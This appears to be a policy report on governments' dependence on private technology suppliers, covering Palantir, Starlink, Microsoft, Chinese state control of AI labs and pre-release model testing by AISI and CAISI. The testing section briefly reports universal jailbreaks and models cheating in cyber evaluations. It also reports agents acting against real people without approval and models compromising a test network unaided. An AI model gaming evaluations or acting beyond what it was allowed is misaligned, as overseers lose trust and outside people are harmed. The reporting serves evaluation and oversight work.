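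The number of licences has grown. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) describes a May 2023 notice in which the Pentagon justified buying Palantir's software without competition. Two years later the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion (DefenseScoop, 2025). In September 2025 the Marine Corps bought a licence covering every Marine (U.S. Marine Corps, 2025).

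Owning the data does not make it easy for the military to change suppliers. Each sensor or database has its own format, and someone has to write software to translate it so that a truck's position means the same thing in a radar track as in a drone video. The version of Maven at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A new supplier would have to rebuild or adapt the translation software.

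Military staffs have also adapted their work to the software. An officer can select a target the software has flagged, compare the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and review the footage on one screen. Units can build their own assistants and small programs with Palantir's tools. If the Pentagon exported its data and stopped using the software, it would probably have to rebuild these programs and retrain users, who reportedly numbered more than 20,000 by May 2025.

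Palantir argues that its platform is open because other companies can plug their products into it. This makes those products easier to replace, but it may make Palantir harder to replace, since a new platform would have to support every product that has been added.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine came to depend on SpaceX's Starlink within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Russia attacked the country's communications as it invaded, and a contractor working for USAID, the US foreign aid agency, identified SpaceX as the only company that could provide low-orbit satellite internet there. In March USAID delivered 5,175 terminals, of which SpaceX had donated 3,667. Hospitals and schools used Starlink to stay online, and the army used it to fly drones and aim artillery.

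The USAID Office of Inspector General's *USAID Did Not Fully Mitigate the Risk of Misuse* (2025) later found that nearly half of the active terminals were in territories that Russia fully or partly occupied, where Russian forces might steal them. SpaceX's terms barred their use in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, but the transfer papers that Ukraine's communications agency signed did not include this restriction. USAID officials said the urgent need for communications outweighed the risk of not tracking the terminals. That is a fair defence of what they did in March 2022, but they did not ask how the terminals were being used until June 2024, after the Inspector General's inspection had begun.

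The inspectors did not investigate the most serious allegation about the service. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the area (reprinted in The Daily Asian Age, 2025). Three people familiar with the order said that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine eventually retook the town. The sources believed Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke a nuclear response, a fear some senior American officials shared. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say which parts were wrong.

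The Kherson report is often confused with a story about Crimea. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off Starlink coverage there to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. In early 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, acknowledged a different restriction, saying the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine using Starlink for offensive purposes such as drone attacks.

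The US military also depends on Starlink and can lose service without anyone ordering a shutdown. In August 2025, a global Starlink outage cut contact with two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats during a test, leaving them drifting off California for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report relayed by Report.az (2026).

The government could reduce its dependence by owning the system. Starshield, SpaceX's military service, was supposed to give it more control, but a dispute in October 2026 put this in doubt. Ukrainian officials said new speed limits had cut the connection to drones in flight and forced units to cancel missions. Musk replied that the US government owned and controlled Starshield and decided any limits (Hindustan Times, *Musk says Trump in charge after Ukraine blames SpaceX's Starshield*). *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and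 Slattery, 2026) cited sources who supported his account. Four days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cited sources who said the decision was Musk's. Trump has denied direct involvement, and SpaceX has blamed technical problems for later disruptions.

Senators of both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*, but there was no public finding by early December. It is worrying in itself that Congress could not find out in two months who had restricted a military service the government paid for.

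### Microsoft's stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of more than 500 people and 22 organisations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. All the accounts were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and private experts that studied major hacks for the government, explained how the hackers got in in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

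When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations as well. Together, the key and the flaw let the hackers open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

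Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing old keys by hand that year after a large outage and had not finished a system to replace them automatically. Microsoft also did not notice the intrusion. The State Department detected it because it had paid extra for a log that recorded access to individual emails. British victims did not have this log, so Britain's cybersecurity agency struggled to check what Microsoft told it.

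The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers stole the key. It soon decided that it lacked the evidence for this explanation, but corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

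The board also found that other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. Competition had therefore produced better security, but Microsoft's customers had not switched providers to get it. The board could only make recommendations, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating the Salt Typhoon attacks on telephone companies.

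### Engineers in China

The other Microsoft case concerns who maintained the Pentagon's cloud. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but much of Microsoft's workforce is abroad. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that the company had got around this rule by using "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances. An engineer in China would describe a task, such as updating a firewall, to an escort, who copied the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's system. Many escorts did not know enough to recognise a harmful command, so their clearances did little to make the arrangement safe.

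Microsoft had used escorts for about a decade and said it had told the government. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company gave the Pentagon's IT agency in February 2025. The plan said that screened staff escorted "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention China or foreign engineers. The agency accepted the plan. Microsoft paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed its security, as government rules allow. Kratos denied that the payment affected its judgement.

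Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the first report. In September the Pentagon banned the practice for all its cloud suppliers and told them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. The Pentagon said it had completed a review but did not publish the findings. Former Pentagon technology chief John Sherman, who had never heard of the escorts, said officials had failed to ask "the perfect question". No public evidence shows that China exploited the arrangement, but the case shows a weakness in buying a service that the customer cannot inspect.

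### How hold-up works

An invented example shows how hold-up develops between a supplier and a customer that cannot easily leave.

Suppose the Pentagon wants targeting software for three years, and two companies each offer it for $300 million. It chooses company A, and Pentagon staff connect their databases to A's software and learn to use it. When the contract comes up for renewal, company B still offers an equally good product for $300 million, but switching would add $60 million in rework and $40 million in lost service, bringing the total cost to $400 million. A can raise its price to just under $400 million and still be cheaper.

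A's software has not improved and costs no more to supply. A can charge the extra $100 million only because of what it would cost the Pentagon to leave. Instead of charging the full amount, A could, for example, add $30 million to the price and insist on restrictions that the Pentagon would pay up to $70 million to avoid.

Suppliers rarely get the full amount, because they care about their reputation and the next contract. The Pentagon can also fix the renewal price while A and B are still competing. But it cannot settle everything in advance. Nobody writing a contract for drone-video software in 2017 could have set sensible terms for language models that suggest courses of action.

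A second supplier reduces the cost of leaving the first if the second's product is already connected and some staff know how to use it. Suppose keeping company B ready for the length of the contract costs $45 million. This figure and those that follow are invented.

| $ million | B not ready | B ready |
|---|---|---|
| Rework if the Pentagon leaves A | 60 | 10 |
| Lost service if it leaves A | 40 | 10 |
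| Most that A can extract | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of keeping B ready | 0 | 45 |
| Highest possible extra cost | 100 | 65 |

The Pentagon reduces its highest possible extra cost by $35 million. If A would have asked for only $30 million, keeping B ready costs more than it saves. B's readiness may still be worth paying for as insurance against an outage or a refusal to supply, provided that A and B do not depend on the same cloud or satellite network. In a June 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton described the same trade-off in the Pentagon's move to several AI suppliers, whose products are harder to combine.

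The government can use the same logic against a company. Suppose company A expects the contract to bring in $90 million more than it costs to run, and could make $30 million by moving the same staff to other work. A should accept terms up to $60 million worse rather than lose the contract. If the government also controls a permit worth $500 million to A's civilian business, it can demand far more, including concessions unrelated to the software.

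The US government and SpaceX have each threatened the other. In 2025, when SpaceX had about $22 billion in US contracts, Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that takes NASA's astronauts into orbit, then withdrew the threat. In November 2026 Jim Himes, the Democrat due to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress might withhold money from SpaceX projects unless the company explained the Starshield restrictions. He objected to paying for "government systems that the government will not fully control" (Mollman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*). Congress had not imposed any restrictions by then. Cutting off government money would hurt SpaceX, but SpaceX knows that it could also damage systems the US military relies on.

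### The AI labs drop their bans

After Google left Project Maven, several leading AI developers kept some form of ban on military work. They abandoned or narrowed these bans within about a year:

- In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons.
- In June Anthropic announced exceptions to its policy for selected government agencies, which allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence.
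- In November Meta let US national security agencies and their contractors use its open-weight Llama models, whose terms had prohibited military use. The same month, Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks.
- In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones.
- In February 2025 Google dropped the limits on weapons and surveillance work that it had published in 2018.

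In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that were the same size as Anthropic's. Google's executives had justified their change by saying that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition. Commercial competition probably mattered too, because once one lab accepted military work, another that refused would lose revenue without keeping AI out of the armed forces.

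The Pentagon now had four willing suppliers, but few of them were ready to take over from one another, so it was less protected from hold-up than it should have been. Anthropic was the first of the frontier companies to put its models on classified networks, and according to CSIS, its models had powered all of the Maven Smart System's language features. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that "we were single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work. The Pentagon ran into this difficulty when it tried to move off Claude in 2026.

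### Buying or building

The argument for commercial suppliers is based on what they have made possible. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This is impressive, but it came from exercises, and a government-owned system built by the same engineers might have done as well. Starlink is a stronger example because the US government would have no comparable service without the network of close to 10,000 satellites that SpaceX built largely for civilian customers. Government-run systems are also not necessarily safer. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its computers.

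Toh and Mullins argue that the Pentagon relies too heavily on outsourcing. From the late 1970s onwards, it outsourced more of its technology because it expected competition to make systems better and cheaper, and it lost the ability to build and maintain them itself. After the Cold War, the defence industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms, and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins want the military to rebuild its own expertise while still buying commercial technology. They say it should start with the data systems that AI models draw on and accept that this will be slower and more expensive at first.

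The hold-up example supports starting with data. A government that owns the data formats and the software connecting its databases can switch AI models at much lower cost. It does not have to train its own frontier model, which would cost far more and soon be out of date. Replacing a company's satellite network would be harder. A Republican congressman has raised the prospect of a Pentagon-built alternative to SpaceX's network, according to Mollman's *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (2026), but building one would take years and a great deal of money.

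Owning a system also helps the government only if it has people who can run it. In the 1940s the government owned the Hanford plutonium plants and still pleaded with DuPont to stay. Starshield presents a similar problem, because the service Ukraine uses runs over SpaceX's commercial satellites, regardless of who controls it under the contract.

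## 2015 to 2026: how China's government directs its AI companies

China's government influences technology companies through laws, party organisations and shareholdings as well as contracts, so it can influence even firms that don't sell to it. American officials usually rely on contracts, which either side can end.

Much of this stems from military-civil fusion, a policy that aims to let the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, draw on the civilian economy. Deng Xiaoping had introduced an older policy in 1978 that encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao launched military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the policy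 is meant to bring civilian technology into the PLA and expose the state-owned arms companies to some competition. Officials now use the term less in public, though their goals for the defence industry seem unchanged.

### Laws, shares and subsidies

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to help with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law also requires the agencies to respect people's rights, and the Chinese government denies that it asks companies to spy on other countries. The secrecy duty makes this denial hard to check, and the law itself doesn't show how often the state demands help from AI companies.

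The Communist Party also has organisations inside firms. Company law requires businesses to accommodate them, and the party's own rules call for one wherever at least three party members work. In a private firm, the party organisation has no formal right to run the business, but it gives officials a regular channel to the managers.

Some internet companies have sold the state a "golden share", a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary followed. Both companies carry news and video, so officials may have cared more about content than about AI.

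The pattern is less uniform among the newer AI labs. *Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells ownership data, traced the shareholders of five of them. A national AI fund holds 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, reportedly the only outside stake with a vote, but the founder, Liang Wenfeng, has 81.6 per cent of the Chinese company and can outvote the fund. Moonshot has no government body among its direct shareholders, but WireScreen traced each investment fund back to its own investors and found 18 government bodies that together hold 18.1 per cent. The largest is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent, and others are city and district offices. These bodies are not a single shareholder with one plan, and Moonshot's founder still holds 51.8 per cent.

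State funding may give China's government more influence over AI companies than its voting rights do. A November 2026 report for the Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee and House committee on China says that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and survive with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Shanghai, for example, announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in 2025 to help firms rent computing power. A lab that needs this support has a reason to follow official priorities even without being ordered to.

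Officials also try to keep people and companies in the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had handed over their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule confirms them.

The evidence on foreign takeovers is firmer. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal on security grounds and the companies had to reverse it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

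### What the army buys

The PLA's own contract notices are the best public evidence that a given company works for the military, since none of these levers proves that it does. McFaul and colleagues used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts published in 2023 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included drones, translation software, simulators and logistics systems. The notices named 1,560 winners, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

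They sorted these suppliers by what each reported about itself. A company that did not report state ownership counted as a "nontraditional vendor", roughly what other writers call a private firm.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total value ($ million) | Average value ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | 242.9 | 747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | 170,048 |
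| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | 161,438 |

The newer firms won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The values leave out contracts with no published price, and the number of contracts won by state-owned companies is estimated from their average value. State-owned arms companies still get the large projects. The leading one, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor won 20 or more.

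That vendor, iFlytek Digital, shows that a company described as private can still have close ties to the state. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet, until 2021, when iFlytek sold its stake to buyers who included iFlytek executives. Another vendor, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA a complete combat drone, which almost no company outside the state sector had done before. Tengden's founder came from a state-owned aircraft designer, and two provincial-level governments invested in the company.

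The sample leaves out classified contracts, which probably include the most sensitive work, and is missing some notices from early 2023. The contracts with a published value total $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study is good evidence that the PLA buys AI from many small, young firms, two-thirds of them founded after 2010. It is much weaker evidence about the labs that make China's frontier models, because the vendors it describes mostly sell drones, sensors, data analysis and training software.

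Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul found in *China’s Military AI Wish List* that the PLA had requested bids for AI for use in every domain of warfare, including software to combine sensor data and help commanders make decisions.

### American accusations

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, which now has 188 entries. The Pentagon said all three were affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*. The ministry oversees industrial policy for the whole country, so a link to it is weak evidence of military work. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless", and Alibaba and BYD also denied it.

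Alibaba sued within weeks, arguing that the Pentagon had no basis in fact or law and had not followed a fair process (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). On 26 October a judge ordered the government not to deny contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. The ruling left Alibaba on the Pentagon's list and did not decide its main challenge (The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*).

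The accusations against DeepSeek are more specific, but the public evidence is thin. Reuters reported in 2025 that US officials believed the company was aiding China's military. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently and that the PLA later used them. Nvidia records obtained by the committee support the claim about technical help, but they date from 2024, when by Moolenaar's account there was no public sign of military use. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. If DeepSeek's weights are public, the PLA could also use them without the company's help.

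Diplomacy affects which companies end up on these lists. The Pentagon posted a version of its list in February 2026, before President Trump's visit to Beijing, and quickly withdrew it. In June, the White House reportedly held back a plan to put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions (Morales, 2026, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*). Whether a company is listed is therefore weak evidence of whether it poses a security risk.

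### Why Beijing allows open weights

In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models. The Chinese state values control, yet it permits such releases even though nobody can recall published weights or see who uses them. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that openness helps China make up for its shortage of computing power. Liang told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States. When a lab publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to the model, which matters because Liang equates four Huawei chips with one from Nvidia.

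Open weights also suit the state's security needs, for the same reasons that Los Alamos wanted its own copy of o3. Ministries, banks and army units can run the models offline, which protects Beijing from Chinese or American companies that might threaten to cut off access or demand better terms.

Spreading Chinese models abroad also appeals to Beijing because it could bring influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, has written that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. The House Homeland Security Committee report and CNAS (2026) describe the spread of Chinese models as a source of dependence that Beijing can exploit. Beijing cannot switch off the copies that users already have, but those users may come to need new versions or support. Some recent Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate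 terms.

Companies have their own reasons to release models openly. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but switched to open releases after DeepSeek became famous by releasing its R1 model. Li Zixuan, a Zhipu product director, said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so Zhipu had to release its models openly to enter the American market at all. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept at least one of its best models closed. These differences suggest that open release is a commercial choice that Beijing has encouraged rather than simply ordered.

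Publishing weights is riskier for China than a Zhipu engineer suggested to Cheung and Wang. The engineer said the danger was small because the United States has better models and hardly anyone else has enough computing power to do serious damage. But a criminal does not need to run a model for millions of users, and the House Homeland Security Committee report says that anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a strong open-weight model.

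### The export controls of October 2026

By the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry had begun discussing restrictions on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. At a roundtable that May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers file a notice for basic open models, undergo a security assessment for frontier ones and, in principle, not publish models that bear on national security.

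On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of exports that China bans or licenses. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. For other large models, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods if the model met any one of these tests:

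- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, use, safety or some other measure.

The calculation test would not yet apply to anyone. ChinaTalk reports that the largest known Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that amount. The parameter test fits Chinese models better, because labs short of computing power often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task, which reduces the computing power needed for training. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters by October. The ranking test is the vaguest because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

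Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let a company export once it had registered the export, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. The exemption protects Kimi K3's published weights but does not clearly cover the next model of that size, whose weights are secret until release. ChinaTalk notes that this gives labs a reason to publish before the rules become final. If the draft passes unchanged, officials will probably learn of a major release in advance and have a legal means of stopping it.

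The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export. AsiaOne reported that letting foreigners use one through a website or app would not count. From the day the ministries published the draft, companies had to register any sale or licensing of the listed technologies to foreigners, and any deal that would put them under foreign control. Such a rule would have covered the sale of Manus.

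China has used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue. A Chinese trade expert promptly advised ByteDance to consider halting the sale talks, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020).

### What closer control does to the risks

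A government with these powers can quickly mobilise companies for defence or repression. In 2018 public protests by Google's employees made the company leave Project Maven. Staff at a Chinese lab who objected to surveillance work would run a much greater personal risk, so the public would be less likely to hear about misuse by the state.

Government control can also slow warnings about technical dangers. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. That report allowed everyone to fix the flaw, but China's industry ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The punishment gave other firms a reason to report flaws to the state first, and an intelligence agency that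 learns of a flaw early can exploit it. An AI lab that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would face similar pressure.

Beijing runs less risk than Washington of a supplier withdrawing, but its firms lose foreign trust as a result. Washington banned DeepSeek from government agencies in October 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). Foreign customers know that Beijing could use the intelligence law against a company and that the company would have to keep quiet, so Chinese firms lose business even if Beijing never uses this power. Open weights solve only part of this problem, because they keep a customer's data away from the developer, but customers still can't see how the model works.

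The effect on concentration is mixed. The PLA's purchases support hundreds of small suppliers, and several labs compete to build frontier models. But Tencent has invested in all five labs that WireScreen studied, and the state has some power over each of them. Having many companies in the market gives citizens little protection if the same government can direct them all.

China's ministries can also make rules faster than a legislature usually can, as the same-day registration requirement showed. But fast rulemaking causes problems when the rules are vague. A lab cannot know in advance whether its model will make the top ten in some ranking, and it may keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters to avoid the paperwork. Alibaba, however, said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Founders who cannot sell to a foreign buyer also lose one reward for taking risks,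 and after the Manus case they may doubt that moving abroad will help. So far these problems are mostly predictions. Chinese labs significantly narrowed the gap with American ones in the summer of 2026, and American limits on chip sales probably held them back more than their own government did.

### Are China's ties tighter than America's?

Chinese law clearly binds AI companies to the state more closely than American law does. The United States can also compel companies to hand over data, as it did under PRISM, but it has no equivalent of the general duty to assist intelligence agencies in Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. It also has no ruling party with branches inside private firms.

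The evidence for the claim is much weaker on ownership and military use. Founders control at least three of the five labs in WireScreen's study. The priced contracts in CSET's sample, which covers two years of PLA purchases, total about half the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract. The comparison is rough because the PLA does not publish its secret contracts and a contract's ceiling can exceed what is spent. Still, the public record shows that American frontier models are used on classified military networks, and it has nothing as detailed about DeepSeek or Moonshot. The US government can also act as abruptly as Beijing, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

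The United States and China differ more sharply in how far a company can challenge a government decision. Alibaba, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon accuses of helping China's military, sued the Pentagon in an American court and won a partial injunction four months later. China's foreign investment law makes the outcome of a security review final, including reviews like the one that undid the Manus sale.

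## From 2023: governments test company models and help protect them from theft

American and British officials rely mostly on AI companies' voluntary cooperation to find out what frontier models can do. Neither governments nor companies can judge the danger well alone. A company knows how it trained the model, can switch off the safeguards, and has unreleased versions, while a government knows which foreign hackers are active and holds classified information about weapons.

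The problem is clearest with nuclear weapons. To tell whether a model has answered a question about bomb design correctly, a tester has to know the right answer, which is Restricted Data that most AI engineers are not allowed to see. In August 2025 Anthropic said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, had given it a list of warning signs that its engineers could read. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that flags dangerous nuclear conversations with Claude.

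### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would have both their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, and that they would protect unreleased model weights from theft. The promises were voluntary, and the companies faced no penalty for breaking them. That October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

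Britain and the United States each founded a testing institute in 2023. By February 2024, the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had begun testing models before their release. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. By the end of that year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that others had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in foreign models. It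 also became the industry's main contact in government and was required to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties, because it both promoted reactors and judged their safety. CAISI's conflict is milder, since it licenses nothing and has no equivalent of the Commission's reactor programme to protect. But because it defends American firms against foreign regulators, it has some reason to be lenient when it tests those firms' products.

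CAISI's role grew in May 2026, when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By October the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

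### How a pre-release test works

A test begins when a company gives the institute access to an unreleased model, and the testers may have only a few days. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

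Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about how well it could carry one out, and some users will find a way past the refusals. Testers measure what the model can do without safeguards, and separately try to break the safeguards. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, some of which may take place on classified systems.

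The tests cover subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Someone could ask each question for a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised the possible harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to published tests.

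A low score may also be misleading. AISI has found that models can do more with more computing power, so a test that allows little computing power may miss a dangerous ability. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

AISI's staff test safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. As of December 2025, though, every system they had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

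Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without its approval. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests.

The company receives the findings and can fix problems before release. The company and the institute choose what to make public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

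Neither institute can block a release if the results are bad, so the company decides what to do. OpenAI, for example, has a "Critical" level for models that could, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. When it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, it stepped up tests of its safeguards and security controls. It later rated both Astra models Critical and released them with safeguards.

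To stop a release, a government needs some other legal power, such as the export controls Washington used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports the results had little influence on the decision.

### The Astra tests

AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI did not expect any public model to solve the test in 2026.

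AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

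AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. The network was smaller than most real ones and had automated protection but no security team or cloud services. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that did not work in the simulation. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details. The test is therefore good evidence of what these models can do inside a network that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or avoid detection.

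The NCSC used the results to advise defenders. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own. He told organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier, and predicted that open-weight models would have similar abilities during 2027. The NCSC could give this advice with more authority than OpenAI because it knows how poorly protected many real networks are. But the advice came about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

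### A Chinese model outside the agreements

Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, has no binding agreement with any Western government. AISI and CAISI could test the model only after Moonshot put it online on 16 July 2026. They published a joint assessment a week later, shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

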